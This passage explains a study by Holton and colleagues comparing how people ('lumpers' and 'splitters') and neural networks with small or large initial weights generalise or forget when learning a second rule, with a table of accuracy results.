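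People showed the same tendency as the networks, but less uniformly. After learning a second rule that differed from the first by 30 degrees, 47.5% of those who had mastered task B applied the new rule to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people lumpers, and they call those who returned to the old rule splitters. The researchers compared the two groups with networks that had small or large initial weights, because small weights encourage shared patterns of activity.

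| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Networks, large initial weights | Networks, small initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy on starting task B | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant without winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Summer accuracy, which requires memorising each plant | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Lumpers gained more from what the tasks shared and were better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter position they had never seen. They were worse at remembering individual plants, so greater effort alone can't explain their results. They were also worse at remembering whether a plant had first appeared in task A or task B (76% correct, compared with 90% for splitters).

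Splitters kept their old answers, but they may have done so by memorising positions rather than by selecting between two stored rules as the flexible network does. Holton and colleagues also simulated networks that had separate modules, replayed old examples or protected important weights. Splitters were more like the networks with large initial weights than any of these, because they generalised poorly even within a task.

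Lumpers may also have still known the old rule. When participants returned to task A, they received feedback about summer positions but not winter ones, so someone who remembered the old angle but used the wrong one couldn't notice the mistake. A few trials with winter feedback would help distinguish forgetting the rule from failing to use it, because someone who still knew the rule should recover it much faster than a newcomer could learn it.
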